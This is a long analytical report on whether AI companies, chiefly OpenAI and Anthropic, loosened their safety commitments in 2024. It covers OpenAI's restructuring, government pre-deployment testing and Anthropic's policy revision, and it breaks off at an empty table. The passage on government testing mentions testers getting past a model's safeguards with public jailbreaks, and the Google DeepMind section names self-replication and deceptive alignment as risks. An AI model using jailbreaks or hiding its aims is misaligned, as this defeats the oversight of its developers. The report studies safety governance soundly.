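Witnesses at a trial can face prosecution for lying, and the other side's lawyers can question them, so their accounts are more reliable than anonymous quotations in a newspaper, at least about specific events. Under cross-examination, Campbell also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, TechCrunch reported. Her speculation is weak evidence about xAI, but it shows that one of OpenAI's critics did not think the company was unusually careless compared with its competitors.

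The choice of witnesses is a bigger problem than their honesty. Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for the worst moments in OpenAI's history and no reason to present reviews that had gone normally. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety, while OpenAI replied that he had been happy with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it. Even if all the testimony about the safety board is true, it doesn't show how often reviews went wrong. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, and the trial coverage describes problems with only two.

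Some of the witnesses also had interests of their own. Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, and she was one of the leaders who agreed to the fallback plan for GPT-4o. According to the subheading of Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, the documents she had kept "mostly confuse her own story". McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman and lost her board seat when he returned, which gave her a reason to defend her vote.

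Their accounts are not fully independent either. According to the New Yorker, Murati supplied material for the memos that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, sent to fellow directors in autumn 2023, and McCauley received those memos. Both witnesses call Altman untruthful, but they may be relying partly on the same incidents.

Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner against Altman, who rejected the attacks on his character. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

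Dates in the trial coverage need checking too. The Piedmont Exedra reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both the AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams, but the company had dissolved Superalignment in May 2024. The mistake could be the witness's or the reporter's. Anyone relying on that article alone would place Superalignment's dissolution after the presidential election instead of almost six months before it.

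The court never decided which side was right. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that an advisory jury found on 18 May that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jurors applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. A ruling on the merits would have concerned charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so it might still have left the disputes over the Deployment Safety Board unresolved.

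## The plan to end nonprofit control of OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit directors could not always trust what executives told them about safety reviews, but they had the legal power to overrule or dismiss those executives. In 2024, OpenAI drew up a plan to take that power away from the nonprofit.

### How the old structure was meant to protect safety

The nonprofit wholly owned a second entity, which managed the for-profit company, according to a letter from Not For Private Gain to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit's board could therefore replace the chief executive or hold back a model without a shareholder vote. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says that the company gave its mission priority over profit and warned investors that it might never make a profit or might spend all its cash on research.

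To put the mission ahead of profit, the board needed both control of the company and a duty to the mission. Directors who owed their first duty to investors would have struggled to justify delaying a profitable product, and directors without control could have objected to its release but not stopped it. The attorneys general provided some outside enforcement, because they supervise charities and could go to court if the board neglected the mission.

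The limit on investors' returns did less for safety. An early investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would have gone to the nonprofit. So the limit mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. It reduced what investors could gain from gambling on an extreme outcome, but it hardly affected whether to launch an ordinary product in May or June.

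OpenAI had already weakened this limit. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* cites a 2023 report that the company would let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. In 2019, OpenAI had said it expected to give later investors lower caps.

OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to the company's technology excluded AGI, so the board could have decided not to sell AGI, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

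### How the plan developed

OpenAI's lawyers wrote in May 2025 that the nonprofit's board had been considering a reorganisation "for the past year", which puts the start at about May 2024. The plan became public in September 2024. On 13 September, Hays (2024) reported in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company’s non-profit corporate structure will change* that Altman had told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI would move away from nonprofit control, probably in 2025. Rumours had circulated for a few months, and insiders had expected something like it since the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman.

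On 25 September, Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* reported that the core business would become a benefit corporation that the nonprofit's board would no longer control. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake, and OpenAI was also trying to remove the cap on returns. Altman would receive equity for the first time. He had said he took none because the board needed a majority of directors without a stake in the company.

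In October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on the condition that it restructured. Engadget, citing a report based on company documents, says the money would become debt unless OpenAI ended nonprofit control of the business within two years. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) instead describes the condition as becoming a more traditional company, with no caps on investors' profits. OpenAI's lawyers confirmed only that recent investments depended on "near-term structure changes". The difference matters because OpenAI could remove the caps without ending nonprofit control, as it eventually did.

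OpenAI published the plan on 27 December, seven weeks after the election. The plan would turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff to run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

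### Did OpenAI need to give up control to raise money?

In 2019, OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By December 2024, it pointed to the hundreds of billions that large companies were investing in AI. It wrote that investors wanted to back OpenAI but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its lawyers later added that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure. They noted that Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta as much as $65 billion, and warned that companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

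This argument has some merit. A nonprofit board can restrain only the company it controls, so if that company falls far behind, the board's caution will not protect anyone from the leading developer's models.

Michael Dorff, a corporate law professor at UCLA, doubted that a cap of 100 times the original investment would put investors off. He told Engadget that the claim "seems rich to me". OpenAI's corporate structure might also have deterred them. Engadget found at least 11 Delaware companies registered to OpenAI, and an investor could reasonably want simpler shares.

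The bigger gap in OpenAI's argument is that it justifies removing the profit caps and simplifying the company's structure better than it justifies ending nonprofit control. In October 2025, the company moved to ordinary shares while the nonprofit kept the power to appoint directors. Investors might have refused those terms a year earlier, but OpenAI did not explain in its December 2024 post why it could not offer them.

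Former employees objected to what the nonprofit would become. Miles Brundage, who left in October, saw "red flags", including silence about who would hold voting rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded charity on the side would leave the business too free to become a "normal company", and argued that the mission also had to guide product decisions, including safety measures. Jan Leike complained that OpenAI was replacing its mission with "much less ambitious charitable initiatives". He wanted the nonprofit to support work such as AI governance and alignment research.

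Leike was working for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and is itself a benefit corporation. Reuters noted that the new structure would resemble Anthropic's and xAI's. So OpenAI was planning to replace the stricter standard it had set for itself with one no lower than those two competitors'.

Dorff's main objection was that a nonprofit is legally required to keep its assets dedicated to its purpose, and that two of this nonprofit's most important assets were its control of OpenAI and its right to the profits from AGI. He doubted that any sum of money would let it fulfil its purpose without that control. Dorff later signed Not For Private Gain's May 2025 letter, so he was a campaigner as well as an expert. Jens Dammann, of the University of Texas, argued more generally that if a benefit corporation's public purpose is broad enough, its directors can defend almost any decision as serving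 it.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thought the nonprofit's board was already failing to exercise meaningful authority over the business. If he is right, the plan would have removed less protection than it seemed to. But the board's power can still be valuable even if it goes unused, and The Markup (2025) reported that Weissman estimated control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion.

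### The attorneys general intervene

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, two weeks after Reuters' report and almost four weeks before the election. State law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) in October that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. That would put the start around April 2024, though he may have been rounding.

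On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It still planned to create a public benefit corporation and abolish the profit caps. Altman said the caps made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI (2025) said it decided to keep nonprofit control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Jennings's office likewise says that the change followed "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general.

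Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta in response to a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. The denial was correct by then, but the petition dated from 9 April, before the reversal, and described the December plan fairly well.

State pressure may not have been OpenAI's only reason to keep nonprofit control. In February 2025, Elon Musk, who was already suing the company, bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unwanted takeover. Nonprofit control could also protect the company's existing leaders. Still, OpenAI and Delaware both credit talks with the states for the decision, and neither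 mentions Musk's bid as a reason.

The May announcement would have left the nonprofit with only limited control over the company. In its letter that month, Not For Private Gain pointed out that a controlling shareholder can elect directors but does not run the company. Directors chosen by the nonprofit would still have had a legal duty to balance the mission against profit, and so would their replacements if the nonprofit dismissed them for favouring profit. The attorneys general's later conditions addressed this problem, but only for decisions about safety and security.

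### The December plan and the final terms compared

OpenAI completed the reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table compares the old structure, the December proposal and the outcome, using OpenAI's post, Not For Private Gain's analysis and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

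| Feature | Old structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Control of the business | Nonprofit has full management control | PBC runs itself; nonprofit is a shareholder | Nonprofit alone appoints directors and can remove them |
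| Safety and Security Committee | Belongs to the nonprofit's board | No mention | Stays with the nonprofit; can halt a release |
| AGI | Nonprofit governs it | No mention | Nonprofit has no separate right to govern it |
| OpenAI's Charter | Applies to the business | No mention | PBC adopts it as its principles |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | No mention; Reuters had reported its removal | None |
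| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI grows enough |
| Supervision by the states | Extends to the business through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and the promises to the states |

The foundation owns 26% of the PBC's shares and still has the sole right to appoint its directors. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Gioino confuses ownership with control in writing that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control".

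In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI did not write this promise into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it is probably not legally binding, according to Not For Private Gain.

The most important safety condition concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in 2024. The committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks, or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

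The committee already had these powers before October 2025. California's agreement traces its authority to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, and calls for a contract giving the committee an approval right "consistent with current practice". The board gave the committee its mandate in the same month that Altman was telling staff nonprofit control would end. The December post did not say what would happen to the committee, and the attorneys general ensured that it survived.

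How much it can do is uncertain. The resolution is not public, and Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time directors can oversee a company of thousands without their own full-time staff. When the reorganisation took effect, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The foundation gets extra shares only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could reward speed when caution would be safer.

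It is also unclear which decisions count as matters of safety and security. Releasing a model clearly does. But Leike's complaint in 2024 was about how much computing power safety researchers received, and a PBC director could argue that this is an ordinary budget decision.

The states kept some ability to respond. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in control of the PBC or in its mission. Directors on the nonprofit's strategy committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior executives must be available quarterly. But the agreement gives California no veto, so Bonta would probably have to go to court if he objected to a change.

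Not For Private Gain considers the result a substantial improvement on the December proposal but a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's earlier control. Other critics were harsher. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported concerns among experts and advocates under a headline that called the settlement "full of holes". Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is arguably a counterexample, but he returned within days, which supports Weissman's broader point.

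Leike got part of what he wanted. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the foundation committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, which covers technical work to reduce AI's risks. That money cannot replace the power to stop a dangerous launch, and the foundation may find it awkward to fund research that exposes problems in OpenAI's own models.

### What the timing implies

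Altman announced the change to staff, and OpenAI accepted money that depended on restructuring, before the 2024 election was decided. The company retreated from part of the plan in May 2025, less than four months after Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order. If looser federal policy had been the main influence, the plan would probably have been cautious under Biden and bolder under Trump.

The plan is only a limited test of federal influence, because Biden's order did not regulate how AI companies were owned or governed. State charity law did, and Trump's revocation of the order left that law in place. The case shows that OpenAI's wish to weaken the nonprofit's control did not depend on the 2025 change in federal policy, and that legal pressure could still restrain the company afterward. Decisions that state law doesn't cover, such as how long to test a model, might have gone differently.

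The plan is also weaker evidence of loosening than an action would be. The nonprofit kept full legal control throughout 2024, and the plan itself did not shorten any test or eliminate any safety researcher's job. But the October funding round was an action, and it made the old safeguards more expensive to keep, because OpenAI risked owing investors $6.6 billion if it failed to restructure.

OpenAI carried out part of the plan in October 2025, when it abolished its caps on investors' profits. A list of safety commitments ordered by date would put that change after the shift in US policy, although Reuters had reported 13 months earlier that OpenAI intended to make it.

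### Did OpenAI drop "safely" from its mission?

In February 2026, Gioino correctly reported that OpenAI had removed "safely" from the mission in its latest tax filing, but was wrong that the word had appeared in every earlier filing. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording in each filing since 2016.

| Filing for | Wording about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
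|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2021 | Develop and deploy "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | The same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes |
| 2024 | None | No |

"Safely" was therefore in only two filings, though all of those before 2024 mentioned safety in some form.

The years in the table are also misleading about when OpenAI changed the wording. Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which still contained the full mission, on 13 November 2024, two months after telling staff about the restructuring. He signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the reorganisation. OpenAI must have changed the wording between those dates, so the "2024" filing is poor evidence of what OpenAI was doing in 2024.

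In the 2024 return, the replacement mission is to ensure "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", a wording that OpenAI says it adopted when it created the for-profit in 2019. The company had used one version in public and a longer one on its tax forms. A passage about the Safety and Security Committee in the same return still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity".

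The change may still have consequences. Willison notes that the tax authorities can use the statement to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if their mission does not mention it. He also sees the change as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. The removal of the phrase about financial return supports that reading at least as well as the removal of "safely", since investors in the new PBC can earn unlimited returns. The attorneys general's conditions still provide some accountability, because they impose safety duties separately from the tax form, and Delaware's account of the mission includes the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

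## Commitments added, rewritten and resisted across the industry

Most of the evidence of loosening in 2024 concerns OpenAI, partly because its former staff spoke up and a lawsuit later exposed its records. A claim about frontier developers in general also needs evidence from other companies, whose published documents from 2024 are mixed. Some companies made their first promises about severe risks that year, while Anthropic rewrote promises it had already made. OpenAI also added safeguards.

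### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed that before the next AI summit, in France, they would each publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also include Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and xAI, which never signed the White House commitments.

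Each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It also had to explain how it chose the thresholds, how it would check whether a model had crossed one, and what it would do if a model had. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. That promise goes further than the White House commitments, which allowed a company to release a model even after testing it and publishing alarming results.

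But each company chose its own thresholds, and a company that set them high enough might not have to act on them for years. Companies could also change their approach if they publicly explained why, and could withhold some commercially sensitive details. The agreement added fairly little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had frameworks, and more for companies such as Meta and xAI, which had not yet published one.

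The deadline was the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, compiled a list of published frameworks. It includes ten of the 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, although xAI had published only a draft. The list does not include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI, so they appear to have missed the deadline, unless they published something that METR did not count.

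Trump revoked Biden's executive order three weeks before the deadline, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the missing frameworks. Four of the six organisations are based outside the United States, and the US companies Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks after the revocation.

### Google DeepMind's first framework

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework on 17 May 2024, the same day that Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities. Google DeepMind (2024) defined seven "critical capability levels" across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model at one of these levels could pose heightened risk without further safeguards. For example, a model would reach one level if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

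The company planned early-warning tests to flag a model before it reached one of these levels. It aimed to run them after every three months of fine-tuning and whenever a model's effective compute grew sixfold. Effective compute measures progress from better training methods as well as from additional computing power.

Google DeepMind's framework was a new but cautious commitment. The company aimed to have it in place by early 2025, so it had not promised to follow it during 2024. If a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, the company could pause work or add procedures, such as more precise tests. The framework described several levels of security, but the company had not yet decided which capabilities would require which level.

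In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called the framework exploratory and said that models of the time could not pose the risks it covered. One critic titled a response *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. That description is reasonable when the framework is compared with Anthropic's policy at the time, but Google DeepMind had no such framework before. The company also kept to its rough timetable for developing the framework, issuing a second version on 4 February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). This version added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model hides aims its developers would not want.

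### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, 11 days after news broke that the company had dissolved the Superalignment team. The committee was not very independent at first. Altman sat on it with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman and five of the company's technical and policy experts (OpenAI, 2024), and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Morris (2024) suggested that Altman's role could attract scrutiny after Leike's criticism.

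The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards. In that time, two of the five experts, Aleksander Madry and John Schulman, left the posts they held when the board appointed them.

The review led to stronger oversight than its start suggested. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, announced that the committee would become an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, and Altman was no longer a member. Together with the full board, the committee had "authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed", and company leaders had to brief it on the safety evaluations of major models.

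This strengthened oversight on paper. The committee was now entitled to regular briefings, whereas OpenAI's earlier directors had learned of the GPT-4 test in India by chance. But the committee still relied on executives to tell it the truth, and the earlier directors had come to doubt that executives did so.

It is hard to tell whether the new power changed any decision. OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the safety results for o1, a model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September, four days before announcing the committee's new powers. The announcement does not name any release that the committee delayed.

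OpenAI did not publish a new version of its Preparedness Framework in 2024. Its *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), dated 7 February, described a revision as "forthcoming". OpenAI therefore went into the Paris summit with the same framework it had before the Seoul summit.

### Government access before release

In November 2023, the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that leading AI companies and governments would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". By late April 2024, only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) access to a model before deployment, according to a Politico report summarised in the AI Safety Newsletter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without letting the institute test it first.

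Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

Members of the UK parliament's science committee also complained that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, in breach of the November agreement, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. UK AISI was more positive, saying that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". Both accounts could be true, since one tested model is roughly consistent with Politico's report.

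On the day of the Seoul agreement, a reporter asked the UK government whether voluntary promises were enough when companies had not provided the access they had already agreed to. The government replied that the new agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The phrase "work together" did not specify which models it covered or how much access companies had to give, so whether they broke a promise depends on how it is read. Even if they broke one, their practice had not become worse, because there was no UK institute to give models to before November 2023. They failed to make an improvement they had advertised, as OpenAI did with its computing pledge.

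Access improved over the rest of the year. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that by the end of August, Clark was saying the UK institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release. Under agreements dated 29 August, the US institute would receive major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after public release and suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson noted that the agreements were not legally binding, and NIST's announcement mentions neither a minimum testing period nor a power to stop a launch.

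Anthropic let the US and UK AI safety institutes test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI let them test o1 before releasing the full version on 5 December. The institutes shared their findings with each company before the launch.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. US testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. UK testers could also routinely get past the safeguards.

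Anthropic released the model anyway. Its policy allowed this because it required only more dangerous models to have safeguards that could withstand persistent misuse. So the government tests gave Anthropic information it might otherwise have lacked, but did not restrict what it could do.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45% of the same 40 challenges with ten attempts at each, against 35% for the best comparison model. They tested an early version that had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the final safeguards, so the released model might have performed differently. They warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement that o1 was safe to release. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in o1's system card but left out the results, so readers had to find them in the institutes' report.

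Despite these limits, the tests improved on OpenAI's practice earlier in the year. METR and Apollo Research had assessed GPT-4o only after its public release, whereas two governments tested o1 before its launch.

Counts of tested models can exaggerate the change. The UK institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, but the institute said it had conducted only "several" tests before release.

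The US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model in October and November 2024, months after its release. According to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they used general benchmarks in mathematics, reading and languages, mainly to learn how to run tests together. The exercise is not evidence that Meta had begun to allow safety testing before release.

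### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the US election. Both versions use AI Safety Levels (ASL), which are sets of safeguards. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, and more dangerous models would need the stricter ASL-3. The table compares the wording of Anthropic (2023) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

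| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between full tests | "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements" | After "six months' worth of finetuning" and similar improvements | Looser |
| Safety margin | "We have aimed to set the size of our safety buffer to 6x" | "informal forecasts" of how further training would affect results | Looser |
| Autonomy | ASL-3 applies at a "50% aggregate success rate" on listed tasks | Reaching a checkpoint "will prompt additional evaluation" | Looser |
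| Hacking | Tests of ASL-3 safeguards must cover "extreme CBRN risks, and cybersecurity" | Hacking ability "may require stronger safeguards than ASL-2 provides" | Looser |
| Defining ASL-4 | "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | Test against "forthcoming" ASL-4 thresholds before deploying an ASL-3 model | Looser |
| Preparing for a pause | "We will manage our plans and finances to support a pause" | "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses" | Looser |
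| Dangerous models from competitors | This "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Looser |
| Automating AI research | Part of "an early guess" at ASL-4 | At least ASL-3 security if a model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level" researcher | Tighter |
| Anonymous reports of violations | Process due "as part of reaching ASL-3" | "maintain a process" at every level | Tighter |
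| Outside review | Not among the procedural commitments | "a third-party review" of compliance about once a year | Tighter |
| Non-disparagement clauses | Not among the procedural commitments | Any such clause "will not preclude raising safety concerns" | Tighter |

Anthropic replaced its fixed rule for the safety margin with judgement. Under the 2023 policy, it tested a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and designed the tests to raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, so the alarm is set at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass. By the next test it could have reached 396 units, still below 600, so Anthropic would have learned of the problem in time.

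In 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval between tests but dropped the fixed margin, so its staff could choose a larger or smaller one. If they set the alarm at 200 units in the same example, a model could pass at 199 and reach 796 before the next test, well past the dangerous level. Anthropic said it made the change because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number.

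The change about competitors may be the most important in the long run. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify its own, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It could substantially loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Under the 2024 version, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

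A reasonable argument for this exception is that if a competitor has already released a dangerous model, holding back a similar one may prevent little additional harm. But the exception makes Anthropic's standards depend on those of its least careful serious competitor, and Anthropic would decide when it applies.

The new policy still protected against a race in other respects. To judge whether a model helped people build weapons, Anthropic would compare it with what they could find online in 2023, so its own models would not seem harmless just because competitors had released newer ones.

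Anthropic published a changelog of what it considered the most notable changes, including the longer test interval and the lost safety margin. The changelog omitted some of the loosening: the delay in defining ASL-4, the removal of the promise to prepare the company's finances for a pause, and the decision to leave hacking without a fixed threshold.

Anthropic also admitted in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it had not fully followed the first version. It finished one set of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of others, an omission that could make a model look slightly weaker than it was. It judged that these lapses created minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. The lapses do seem small, but relaxing a fixed rule after breaking it makes future violations less likely without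 necessarily making the company safer.

Outside reactions were mixed. Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, wrote in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that six months between tests seemed acceptable for now. Stein-Perlman was more worried that the chief executive and one other officer made the major decisions, and wanted strong outside auditing. A critic in the discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called the change "strictly worse" because staff would now design the tests as they went along and a chief executive with strong reasons to launch would review the results.

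On balance, the revision modestly loosened Anthropic's written commitments. Much of the loosening was in the rules about when Anthropic must test or stop, while the tightening was mostly in procedure. The revision was not "strictly worse", though, because of its additions, particularly the outside review and the threshold for automated AI research.

The revision had little immediate effect on practice, because Anthropic had found that its models were still well short of the thresholds.

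Anthropic also kept its central promise, to pause training if a model became too capable for its security measures. It made larger changes later. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 version (Anthropic, 2026) the policy's most significant update yet.

### Rules on military use

Three developers relaxed their rules on military or intelligence work in 2024. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January, according to The Intercept, but still prohibited using its products to develop weapons. In June, Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but not to design weapons or carry out domestic surveillance. Meta, which had forbidden military use of its Llama models, opened them to US defence agencies and contractors on 4 November, the day before the presidential election.

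These changes to military-use rules are separate from cuts to safety work, though the two are often grouped together. Military-use rules determine who may use a model and for what purpose, while tests for catastrophic risk measure what the model could do in anyone's hands and whether its safeguards would hold. A company can therefore start selling to an army in the same year that it begins testing its models more thoroughly.

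People who are equally worried about AI catastrophes also disagree about whether democracies' armed forces should use AI, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether a rushed test for biological weapons risk is worse than a thorough one.

The two issues overlap because soldiers might rely on a model that makes mistakes, and secrecy can prevent outsiders from learning about failures. OpenAI and Meta also withdrew public restrictions, which is a kind of loosening. But none of these changes shows that a company tested its models less carefully. They also didn't require a change of president, since the Biden administration was itself encouraging national security agencies to adopt frontier AI.

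### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have turned some voluntary promises into law. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed.

OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could drive talent out of California. Goldman reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders replied in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo called OpenAI's opposition "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He said the plan was for companies to make voluntary commitments that could later serve as a template for legislation.

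Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments. After legislators adopted many of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Opposing a bill does not break a safety commitment, and OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with what Altman had told the Senate in 2023. Some critics of SB 1047 sincerely believed it would punish developers and hold back useful AI. But Congress was not close to passing an equivalent law, so defeating the state bill kept safety promises voluntary for the time being. Three months after promising in Seoul to write safety frameworks, several companies resisted a legal duty to do something similar. This shows that they wanted to keep the freedom to loosen their commitments, but it does not show that they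 had already loosened them.

### The record of each developer

The table separates new promises from evidence that a company kept them. It leaves out the rules on military use, for the reasons given above.

| Developer | Loosening in 2024 | New promises in 2024 | Promises kept by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
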